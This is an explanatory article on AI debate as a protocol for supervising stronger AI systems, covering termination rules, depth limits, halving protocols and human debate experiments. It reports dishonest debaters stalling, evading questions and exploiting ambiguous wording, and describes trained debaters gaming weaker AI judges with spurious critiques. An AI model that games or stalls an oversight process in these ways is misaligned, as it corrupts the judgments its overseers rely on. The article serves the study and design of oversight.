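# How AI debate protocols stop endless questioning without shutting out valid objections

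## AI debate and why any answer can be questioned again

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents the method as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still watch one and tell whether it landed. Hardly anyone can check a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics they have never studied. A second AI system could point out a flaw in the proof, but the person would then have to tell whether the flaw is real, and the report of the flaw may contain a mistake that somebody has to point out in turn. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the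 remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses "debate protocol" to mean the rules that constrain the debaters, together with instructions for how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Because a debate has to end somewhere, those rules must include a termination rule, meaning any rule that guarantees an end. A poorly designed termination rule can cut off a debater who was about to say something true.

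### The basic game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning. Neither has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues hoped that training would lead both to the truth. In experiments, though, researchers often assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest one to defend a wrong answer.

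"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped listening here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each of these statements and be wrong, so the debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, and a debater who switches to another (Hawaii, say) loses. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the judge sees a single path through it. That path is useful evidence because each debater had an incentive to steer it towards the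 other's weakest point.

Irving and colleagues hope that lying in the debate game is harder than refuting a lie. A liar must keep a false story consistent under any question the opponent may ask, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. They treat this as an empirical question and ran a small test. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, received only the pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, and 74.4% if it did not.

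That test was easy for debate, since the debaters could not misstate a pixel and the game ended after six pixels whatever either side wanted. Results from debates in language are more mixed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which debate helped human or AI judges, along with exceptions where there were fewer rounds or the debaters had less of an information advantage over the judge.

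### Recursion: debating one piece at a time

A single chain of statements may be enough for a debate about vacations, but in a large argument the debaters need a way to narrow the dispute, and they usually use recursion. A debater splits a claim into sub-claims that together are meant to support it. The opponent objects to one of them, and the next round is about that sub-claim, which is split in turn. This continues until the two sides disagree about a leaf claim, one small enough for the judge to decide directly, and the verdict on that claim settles the whole debate.

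Counting primes shows how much work debate can save a judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice then gives a separate count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks. After twenty rounds (2^20 is a little over a million), only one number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done about twenty additions and one primality test, instead of testing a million numbers. The complexity results for debate generalise this method, though they assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

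Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, turned recursion into detailed rules and tested them on tricky physics questions, with people playing the debaters. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four short claims, and each may then object to the other's particular claims or to the overall structure of the argument. A debater who faces an objection either concedes it or challenges it, which means insisting that the objection is wrong and accepting that the debate may be decided on that point. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. If nobody has challenged an objection, or the debate has reached its depth limit, the judge decides the current round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

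Without that last rule, the procedure could continue indefinitely. Each sub-claim needs support, which consists of more sub-claims, and each objection is itself a claim that the other side can object to.

### The trilemma

Sextus Empiricus described this difficulty around 200 AD in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which sets out five patterns of argument that sceptics used to bring an opponent to suspend judgement. Three of them concern what happens when somebody keeps asking "why?". Each reason may need a further reason, without end; a reason may rely on the claim it was supposed to prove; or the speaker may stop and take something for granted. The five patterns are traditionally credited to a sceptic named Agrippa, so the problem posed by these three is called "Agrippa's trilemma". In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert named it the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself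 and his horse out of a mire by his own hair.

A debate can easily produce an endless chain of questions. Bob says that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Alice asks how he knows, and he quotes the passport office. She asks whether the office's estimate holds in summer, he cites last summer's figures, and she asks who compiled them. Each question is reasonable, but the judge is no closer to choosing between Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues say that debate is not working if each new statement still makes the judge switch sides at the end. They suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate to see whether it settles.

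Either side can make a debate circular. Bob might defend the two-week estimate by citing the passport office's reliability, then defend that reliability by citing the accuracy of the office's estimates. A questioner can do it by repeating a question. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, an account of later experiments, describes this problem in debates where chance decides which debater picks the next topic. A dishonest debater can ask the same question again whenever it gets to pick, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand.

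The remaining option is to stop at something accepted without further argument, and every protocol that produces verdicts does this in some form. A debate that never ends has no winner, and a circular debate never ends unless a rule cuts it off, in which case the cutoff is the stopping point. A designer can choose where the debate stops and who decides that. The vacation debate stops at the statement after which one side resigns, the digit game at the sixth pixel, and the prime count at a single number that the judge tests. Under the rules of Barnes and Christiano's *Writeup*, a debate stops at whatever the debaters no longer dispute, or whatever they are still debating when the rounds run out.

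Sextus Empiricus had a good objection to people who stop giving reasons and simply assume a claim. If one speaker may assume something without proof, the opponent has an equal right to assume the opposite. And if bare assumption is good enough, the speaker could just assume the conclusion instead of arguing for it.

Debate offers a partial answer, best illustrated by another game from Irving and colleagues. Two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel of it. Suppose Alice claims that a certain spot is green. If that is false, Bob can reveal a pixel there and win. If he lets the claim stand, the judge has a reason to accept it. The claim is still unproven, but it is more than a bare assumption because Bob had both the means and the motive to refute it. Alice could not have assumed "it is a cat" in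 the same way, because Bob disputes that and no single pixel would settle it for the judge.

The reply is only partial because it relies on the opponent being able to find the fault, which fails for obfuscated arguments, and on the judge accepting premises that both debaters accept. It would not persuade a thorough sceptic either. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of belief can end a chain of reasons. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without resting on other beliefs. Positism, which Comesaña and Klein (2026), in *Notes to Skepticism*, trace to Van Cleve, holds that a chain may start from beliefs with no justification at all. The designer of a protocol probably doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because training only needs verdicts that are right often enough to make honesty the best strategy, a much weaker requirement than certainty.

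### Three things an objection can attack

Where a debate may stop also depends on what the debaters are allowed to dispute. Suppose a friend says that the group will make the six o'clock film because the bus leaves at half past five and the ride takes twenty minutes. Someone could dispute a sub-claim by pointing out that on Sundays the bus leaves at a quarter to six. Someone could also accept both times but dispute the inference step, the move from the sub-claims to the conclusion, because the bus stops a fifteen-minute walk from the cinema. Or someone could dispute the wording by asking whether "leaves" means leaves the depot or leaves the group's own stop. That question sounds pedantic, but if the timetable gives the time at a depot fifteen minutes up the road, the group will miss the start even though the friend read it correctly.

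If the rules allow objections only to sub-claims, an honest debater has no good way to challenge the other faults. *Debate update* records this problem: dishonest debaters offered claims that were each correct but misleading when taken together, and the honest debater had to pick one of those correct claims to dispute. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer the sub-claims favour, so that a debater could dispute the inference step. This creates another regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. The judge need not understand every term to rule on a dispute about an inference. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory but can see that three agreed statements about "free functors" and "left adjoints" imply a fourth.

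An ambiguous word lets a debater switch from one defence to another. Barnes and Christiano's *Writeup* gives an example with primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose it argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both sub-claims are true, but adding them counts 5 twice, so the inference step fails. If "between" excludes 5, the addition is valid but the second sub-claim is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. The dishonest debater wants to see which part is attacked and then choose the reading that protects it. The rules therefore let the honest debater, before choosing which part to attack, ask what "between" means and put the question to a copy of the opponent that does not know which part will be attacked.

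### The two errors of a termination rule

A termination rule can end a debate before a debater can raise a valid objection. If the vacation debate had stopped after three statements, Alaska would have won because of a passport problem that Bob could have answered in one sentence.

The opposite error is to let a baseless objection consume the debate or force a draw. Irving and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a debater answers every question by saying that nobody can know. A debate is useless if that answer always wins, so they want judges to reward an admission of ignorance, but only if the debater argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. They also warn that this balance is only partly measurable. Overuse of the answer would show up quickly, but a debater who claims to know what nobody knows could go unnoticed if the opponent cannot win by pointing it out.

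Tightening a rule to prevent one error tends to make the other more likely, since a shorter debate leaves less room for both stalling and replies. Both errors can also occur in the same debate. If the number of statements is fixed, a debater who has to answer one empty question after another may have no statements left to raise a valid objection of its own.

People can walk away from a stalled argument in everyday life, but a debate used to train an AI system has to receive some label even if it goes nowhere, because its purpose is to produce rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate in this role, as a way for a weaker judge to label a stronger model's answers. Once trained, the system can answer questions directly, so its users need never see a debate.

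Some arithmetic shows the trouble. Score a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as 0.5, and suppose that the judge sides with the honest debater in nine out of ten debates that reach a proper end. The dishonest debater then expects 0.1 per debate. If it can stall a fraction *s* of its debates into draws, it expects

0.5*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.1 + 0.4*s*.

A debater that stalls one debate in four doubles its average reward, from 0.1 to 0.2. If it stalls all of them, both debaters receive 0.5 and the reward no longer depends on who was right. Having the judge guess the winner of a stalled debate leaves the average rewards the same if the guess is no better than chance. Discarding stalled debates lets a losing debater avoid its loss by stalling. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a debater can learn to stall without planning to. Irving and colleagues point to a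 related habit in Go, where a player who is behind starts a large, risky fight because only winning counts and a quiet game means defeat.

Debaters in recent experiments have learned something close to stalling. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback) describes another study, in which researchers trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI model as judge. The answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem for debate training. A spurious critique that fools the judge wins the debate rather than stalling it, but it is still an empty objection that earns a reward. In the first paper's own training runs, debate kept the judge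 robust, and its main benefit emerged only over the course of training. A protocol's loopholes can probably take just as long to appear, so a handful of debates between untrained systems is a poor guide to either its benefits or its loopholes.

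## Deciding where questioning ends

A debate ends when the dispute narrows to a leaf claim, which the judge decides directly, or when the debate reaches its depth limit, the largest number of recursive rounds the rules allow. Ideally every debate would end at a leaf claim, and the depth limit is a backstop for debates that don't reach one.

Suppose an auditor claims that a company's 4,096 receipts add up to the total in its accounts, and an opponent says they don't. The auditor sorts the receipts into eight piles and states a sum for each. The opponent names a pile whose sum is wrong, the auditor splits that pile into eight, and they repeat the process. The disputed pile holds 512 receipts after one round, 64 after two, 8 after three and 1 after four. Three rounds are enough if the judge is willing to add up eight receipts, but if the limit is one round, the judge has to add up 512 or guess.

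The two stops therefore have to be set together. If an argument has *N* basic steps, each round splits it into *b* equal pieces, and the judge can check *L* steps directly, the debate needs log_*b*(*N*/*L*) rounds, rounded up. For the receipts, that is log_8(4,096/8) = 3. The formula is exact only for arguments that split evenly, but a designer still needs to know all three quantities before choosing a limit, and *L* is the easiest to forget.

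As the vacation debate showed, a judge's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to *L*. A better test is whether the verdict would stay the same whatever the losing side said next. A claim about the amount printed on one receipt easily passes this test, but a claim that the receipt is genuine may not.

### What a debate of limited length can settle

In theory, even a fairly short debate can settle very hard questions. Irving and colleagues show this by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer only the questions it can solve within that time. If a debater may show it one statement, it can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. With two debaters, Alice and Bob, the question becomes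 whether there is a statement Alice can make such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to the question.

If the number of turns may also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Examples include who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both players play perfectly, and how a simulation ends after exponentially many steps if its state can always be described briefly.

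The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may take more computing power than anyone could ever build, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also assumes the designer can pick a suitable judge for each problem, whereas real designers have to work with the people or models they can get. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE. Still, the result shows that the length of a debate need not grow in proportion to the size of the argument it settles.

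### The halving protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set out a protocol for disputes about a computation, built on the same idea as the prime count. Both debaters and the judge know the program and its input. Debater A claims that the program ends with a certain result after *T* steps, and debater B disputes this. They proceed as follows:

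1. A states the configuration in the middle, meaning the complete contents of the program's memory after *T*/2 steps.
2. B names the half that contains an error, either from the start to the middle or from the middle to the end.
3. They discard the other half and treat the named half as a new computation, with its own start, end and middle.
4. When only one step remains, the judge carries it out and compares the result with A's claim.

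In a small example, the program starts with 3, and at each step it doubles the number, adds one and keeps the last two digits. After eight steps the true result is 23, but A claims 43. A says the number after four steps is 83. Four steps from 83 lead to 43, so the second half is correct. But four steps from 3 lead to 63, so B says the error is in the first half. A then says the number after two steps is 15, which is true. The error must therefore be between steps two and four, and B picks that part. A says the number after three steps is 41. One step from 41 leads to 83, so B picks the step from 15 to 41. The judge doubles 15, adds one and gets 31 instead of 41, so A loses.

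A could have hidden the error in any of the eight steps, but as with the prime count, if the whole is false, at least one half must be false too. If instead A is honest and B is lying, every half that B names is correct, so the debate ends at a correct step.

Each round halves the number of steps in dispute. In a computation of 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, ten rounds leave 1,024 in dispute and twenty leave one. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. This is also why PSPACE is bounded by memory rather than time. A machine with *S* bits of memory has only 2^*S* possible memory contents, and once it repeats one it is in a loop, so about *S* rounds are enough for any run that finishes.

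For this kind of dispute, the depth limit prevents endless questioning without cutting off valid objections. Every move by B halves the dispute, so B can't prolong the debate, and twenty rounds are always enough to reach a step that the judge can check. But this depends on B knowing which half is wrong, and B can't always find the flaw in a false argument with reasonable effort.

### What the debaters and the judge have to do

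The PSPACE result would be of little use if the honest debater needed unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a debate "doubly efficient" if the honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of work and the judge needs far less. In the halving protocol, an honest A runs the program once and looks up the middle configurations when needed. An honest B reruns the disputed part each time, which takes *T* steps, then *T*/2, then *T*/4, and so on, for a total of less than 2*T*. With some bookkeeping, the honest side's work is of the order of *T* log *T*, and it can win even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

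The judge reads roughly log *T* configurations and carries out one step. If some steps of the "program" are questions for a person, the judge may have to ask a person one of them at the end, but the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. An AI system works through the whole literature, and people judge only a disputed step.

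A constant number of human judgments can still be a large number. People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the paper also has a version in which A states how likely a human rater is to see one. If A says three in four and B objects, the judge asks a number of raters and compares their answers with A's figure. This only works if small errors in these probabilities can't add up to a different final answer. The paper measures this with a number *K*, which limits how far the final answer's probability can move relative to the change in the raters' probabilities. In the protocol as written, the judge draws 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100 samples. For *K* = 1 that is about 20 million human judgments, and the number grows with the square of *K*. The constants in a proof are usually generous, so a real debate might need far fewer, but a designer can't work out how many from the theorem.

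Another version has no recursion. A writes out the entire computation, B points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper calls this "cross-examination" because the rules also allow questions to separate copies of each debater. One round may be enough if a designer has a complete written argument and a judge who can look up a single line of it.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the judge's calculation, and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the step's two inputs and its result. If the calculation has *m* steps, this takes log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for 1,048,576 steps. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of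 bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If every bit of the input could matter, a judge can hardly do better, because the judge must be able to reach every bit, and *k* yes-or-no lookups can lead to at most 2^*k* different places.

The paper concludes that about 20 lookups are enough for an input of a million bits. This is close to the minimum, and it applies when the judge's calculation is about as long as the input. If the calculation takes a trillion steps, the same method needs 43 lookups. Both figures count bits read, not human judgments. Most of the bits only tell the judge where to look, and the one claim found there could take a person an afternoon to assess. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between actual language models scale this way.

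### When every argument has a reply

Halving must end because each round makes the dispute smaller, but an argument in ordinary language isn't guaranteed to end. Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts from the hope that for every bad argument, somebody can explain to the judge why it is bad. Demski calls this explanation a "defeater". A defeater can also be misleading, in which case it has its own defeater. In the comments, he and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discuss what happens if good arguments also have convincing replies.

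If every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, whoever speaks last wins. When Alice speaks first, Bob wins a debate of four statements and Alice wins a debate of five, whatever the question. If chance decides when the debate ends, each side wins about half the time. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only stable strategy in this situation. Such a rule can reward only what happens in the debate, where every statement can be convincingly rebutted. For any honest strategy, there is an equivalent one that is sometimes dishonest and scores just as well. Demski came to agree that nothing would then distinguish an honest outcome from a dishonest one for sufficiently clever debaters, and he gave up most of his case for the unusual payoffs proposed in the essay.

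If the dishonest debater eventually runs out of convincing replies to honest arguments, and this happens within the permitted length, the honest debater wins regardless of who was due to speak last. Shah also described an intermediate case, in which most lines of argument end quickly but a few go on forever. Honesty is usually the better strategy there, but a dishonest debater who steers the debate onto one of the endless lines can do just as well.

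Shah had a proof for debates of unlimited length. It assumes that the correct answer rests on a finite tree of sub-claims, that the judge can verify each leaf, and that the judge can tell whether a set of true sub-claims supports the claim above it. The honest debater presents the top of the tree. Each time the opponent disputes a sub-claim, the debate moves down one level, so after finitely many rounds it reaches a leaf that the judge confirms. But if debates are limited to *N* rounds, the proof requires every question to have a tree no deeper than *N*, which Shah thought was probably false. Another commenter pointed out that the limit causes trouble only for questions where no answer has a short enough tree. If any answer has a tree that ends within the limit, it beats answers that have only deeper trees.

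Demski's main objection was that an opponent may refuse to go down the honest debater's tree of sub-claims. In his example, the honest debater argues that 2 + 2 is 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent disputes none of these steps, but argues that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the honest debater asks which of its sub-claims is wrong, the opponent replies that something in the argument must be, but that finding it could take a long time, and invites the honest debater to look for a mistake in the opponent's argument. If the debate turns to whether 2 + 3 is 6, the opponent can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and then that 2 + 5 is 8. These false sums are consistent with each other, so the opponent can continue indefinitely without contradicting itself.

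Any judge who can add would stop this, but the same tactic could work with sums the judge can't do. So requiring that honest arguments run out of replies isn't enough, and the protocol also needs a rule about whose claims the next round examines. Shah suggested following both sides' arguments in parallel, which would double the work.

### What the condition demands of real subjects

Whether a debate runs out of convincing replies depends on the judge as well as the subject, because the judge decides which replies are convincing. A dispute about a sum ends quickly if the judge can add, but it could continue much longer if the judge takes seriously the suggestion that the calculator is broken. If debates on some subject never seem to end, a better judge may therefore help more than a higher limit on their length.

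Computations meet the condition by design, and so do games with a fixed maximum length. Some subjects, such as Go, meet it in nearly every case that matters. Irving and colleagues note that professional games of Go hardly ever last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed artificial games of more than 10^47 moves. A limit of a few hundred moves would therefore be long enough for almost all games other than the artificial ones.

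Disputes about facts usually end at a record or a measurement. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a delivery arrived on Tuesday. One produces the warehouse log, the other objects that the clerk sometimes fills it in late, and the first produces a dated photograph. Somebody could still object that the camera's clock was wrong or that the file had been tampered with. To end the debate, the designer has to choose a standard of evidence, for example that a dated photograph counts unless the opponent shows a specific fault in it. That standard will occasionally exclude a correct objection.

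It is harder to decide where questioning should end in subjects full of exceptions. A commenter on Demski's essay imagined a debate in which A speaks for 10 minutes, B explains for 20 minutes why A is wrong, A replies for 40 minutes, and B for 80. Each speaker accepts that the previous argument holds in most cases but describes a special situation in which it doesn't. At this rate the tenth speech would last more than 85 hours. Such a debate may well have an end, but the speeches soon become too long for a judge to hear.

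A debate can end sooner if its question is narrower. A debate over "Should this patient have penicillin?" might cover a rash she had in childhood, the fact that viruses cause many such rashes, and a note in her records that her lips had swollen at the time. Each of these could change the judge's mind, but her records contain a limited number of such facts. In a debate over "Is penicillin safe?", a debater can always bring up another kind of patient.

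Some questions have a true answer that no available argument can establish. Demski gave the example of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the true answer is fish, nobody today could show it. Shah replied that an AI system should say that nobody can tell, or at most guess from what Greeks usually ate. If the opponent claims to know more, the honest debater challenges it to show how. So the condition requires the best answer that the available evidence supports to outlast its rivals, but it doesn't require every truth to have a short argument.

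Demski still doubted that even this holds. He thought it safer to assume that a convincing reply to anything exists among all possible strings of text, and to hope only that honest replies are easier to find. If so, debate works because the debaters are not clever enough to find the best lies. That might be enough for a while in training, but this protection weakens as the debaters get stronger. Demski wrote that spelling this out had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

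### Questions with no last step

The halving protocol needs a last step, because A has to state the final result before anybody can ask about the middle. Some questions have no last step. Suppose a town wants to know whether its new flood wall will hold back a certain storm, and everyone trusts the simulation software. The software divides the river into cells, and smaller cells give more accurate results. Cells of 10 metres are better than cells of 100 metres, but a simulation with cells of a millimetre would take longer than anybody can wait. The answer presumably stops changing much below some cell size, but the judge doesn't know what that size is.

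The debaters can argue about that point first. Alice says the town stays dry, and commits to the claim that every simulation with cells of 10 metres or less will show it dry. Bob says it floods, and commits to the claim that every simulation with cells of one metre or less will show it flooding. The protocol then uses the smaller of the two sizes, one metre. Both claims cover a simulation at that size, and they contradict each other, so at least one must be false. That simulation is a finite computation, and the debaters can settle its result by halving.

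Neither debater had to prove anything about the infinitely many finer simulations, but the method relies on the answer settling on one value as the simulations get finer. The running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on never settles, because it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If Alice commits to 1 and Bob to 0, both are wrong, and the verdict depends only on whether they stop at an odd or even number of terms.

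A debater who is losing could also name a threshold that requires more computation than anyone can do. Making the cells one tenth as wide multiplies their number by a thousand and, if the time steps have to shrink in proportion, multiplies the debaters' computation by ten thousand. The judge's work would barely increase, because this adds only about 14 rounds of halving. If Bob had said one millimetre instead of one metre, the debaters' computation would grow by a factor of a trillion.

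The obvious remedy is to cap the size of the computation, which again limits depth. As with other depth limits, the answer might change just beyond the cap. A debater who believes this should be able to argue that the question is undecided at every feasible resolution, and should win if that is true.

### How a bad depth limit shows

A limit that is too low leaves the judge with a claim it can't decide. The debate still produces a verdict, so the record of wins and losses doesn't show the problem. One sign that the limit is too low is that later checks find the judge did little better than chance on the final claims. Another is that verdicts change when the same debates run for one more round.

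Irving and colleagues propose letting debaters claim that a question can't be settled within the move limit. Suppose the limit is 100 moves and the question is who wins a certain game. Alice may say that the game will take too long to resolve. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice was right that it couldn't, and the judge can declare the question undecided instead of guessing. The possibility of a very long game doesn't prove Alice's claim, because she has to keep the game going against an opponent who is trying to end it.

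Setting the limit too high has drawbacks. In halving, an extra round does little harm, because B knows which half is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calculates the harm when B doesn't know. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true because most papers in the field support it, and says that two thirds do. If most don't, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of those supporting papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one. If Alice defends that paper with a similar argument, he faces the same odds again. His chance of following the lie through every round could be as low as 1/4 for one round, 1/16 for two, and 1/1,024 for five.

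An honest Alice never loses under this protocol, so a single loss shows that she lied, and Bob can repeat the debate to try to get one. But to be 95% sure of catching a lie five levels deep, he needs about 3,070 debates, each ending in a human judgment. With ten levels, he would need more than three million. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only to get verdicts. Checking every claim would take far more judgments, since five levels with 99 papers each come to about 9.5 billion leaf claims.

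Errors also add up with depth. In the halving protocol, if an honest B even once challenges a half that is correct, a dishonest A can tell the truth from then on and win. The following table shows the effect on a computation of 1,048,576 steps, using invented error rates. It assumes that an honest B makes this mistake in 2% of rounds, that the judge misjudges one step in a thousand, and that any such error loses the debate for the honest side.

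| Rounds | Steps left for the judge | Judge makes no mistake | B makes no mistake | Neither makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | about 0% | 90.4% | about 0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 35.9% | 81.7% | 29.3% |
| 12 | 256 | 77.4% | 78.5% | 60.7% |
| 15 | 32 | 96.8% | 73.9% | 71.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.9% | 66.8% | 66.7% |

The best limit here is 15 rounds, although the judge's task would be easiest at 20. More careful debaters would raise the best limit, and a more careful judge would lower it. The honest side loses about five percentage points if the debate goes too deep, but more than forty if it stops at ten rounds. So with error rates like these, a designer who is unsure should probably allow a few extra rounds.

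The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the judge's mistakes are random. The dishonest debater in the worked example chose where to put the false step, and it could have chosen a step it expected the judge to get wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list judges who are reliably wrong about some questions as an open problem. Even if a judge is right about 99% of leaf claims, a debater who knows the other 1% can try to make every debate end on one of those claims.

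## Allowing one challenge per round

A depth limit only helps if each round makes the dispute smaller. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Barnes, Christiano and Irving ran debates between people and found that the dispute often didn't get smaller. In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. Barnes and Christiano's *Writeup* describes how dishonest debaters avoided defending their claims. They ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, asked new questions to take control of the discussion, and kept repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

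In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities, which left all three questions unanswered. A judge can't punish a debater just for asking what a phrase means, because honest debaters sometimes need to ask too. Judges also struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

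A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework. An honest debater that spent its turns attacking the framework seemed to do worse than one that got to present its own case.

### The physics debates

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight in water, the bubble weighs almost nothing, and the ice weighs the same after it melts. A debater who understands this can be sure of the answer, but the bubble can easily confuse a judge.

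Good questions were hard to find. The team dropped one about slinkies because, although videos showed what a slinky does, the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation for it. Other questions turned out to have reasonable second answers, which the team noticed only when it tried to write dishonest arguments for those answers.

The team first planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It would have compared their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush. But the debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one and could talk to the debaters, so the team concluded that it needed better rules.

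The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most 10 minutes of reading and thinking. The *Writeup* gives no success rate for either the free-text debates or the structured ones that replaced them. At that stage the team was mostly testing its rules internally and still finding failures easily. The rules are therefore best read as repairs to problems the team had seen, with no measurement of how well they work together.

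Debate is convenient to test on people. Barnes told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that testing a tree of 30 sub-questions would take 30 people if each could see only a small part of the problem. A debate follows one path through the tree, so it needs two debaters and a judge.

### The rules in order

In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round goes as follows:

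1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims, and the whole argument, including the statement it supports, must fit into 250 characters (about 40 words).
2. Both debaters then write objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time. They may make any number of objections, but these must fit into another 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
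4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the depth limit falls by one. Whoever wins the next round wins the whole debate.
5. If nobody has challenged an objection, or the depth limit has reached zero, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

These rules block most of the tricks from the free-text debates. While rounds remain, a debater must concede or challenge an objection instead of ignoring it. Neither side can impose its framework by speaking first. A debater's best point from the first round helps little in the third unless it bears on the statement still in dispute.

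The remaining trick, ambiguous wording, is the reason the rules let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of its opponent.

### Why the questioning stops

A debate under these rules has at most one more round than its depth limit. In each round, the two debaters together write up to 1,000 characters, or slightly more if they quote a cross-examination. A depth limit of five therefore allows six rounds and about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words. A judge can read this in four or five minutes, which leaves some time to think.

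Suppose each round produced six challenged objections, and each of those got its own round. The first round would lead to six more, those to 36, and so on, reaching 9,331 rounds in total by the time the depth limit hit zero. The judge would need more than 100 hours to read them. Even two challenges per round would lead to 63 rounds, which would take about 45 minutes to read. So the depth limit keeps a debate short only if the rules also limit how many objections the debaters pursue in each round.

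Somebody has to choose which objection that is. The *Writeup* doesn't settle on a rule, and in the meantime the team let the dishonest debater choose, which makes the test cautious. An honest debater makes only objections it believes are right and challenges only those it believes are wrong. Unless it is mistaken, it is on the right side of every challenged objection, so it should be able to win whichever one its opponent picks.

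The choice of which objection to debate still matters if some truths are harder to explain than others. Suppose three objections have been challenged, and the honest debater would win debates about them 95%, 90% and 60% of the time. The dishonest debater would pick the third. If the objection were chosen at random, the honest debater would win about 82% of the time on average. If the honest debater wins reliably when the opponent chooses, they should do at least as well under any other rule.

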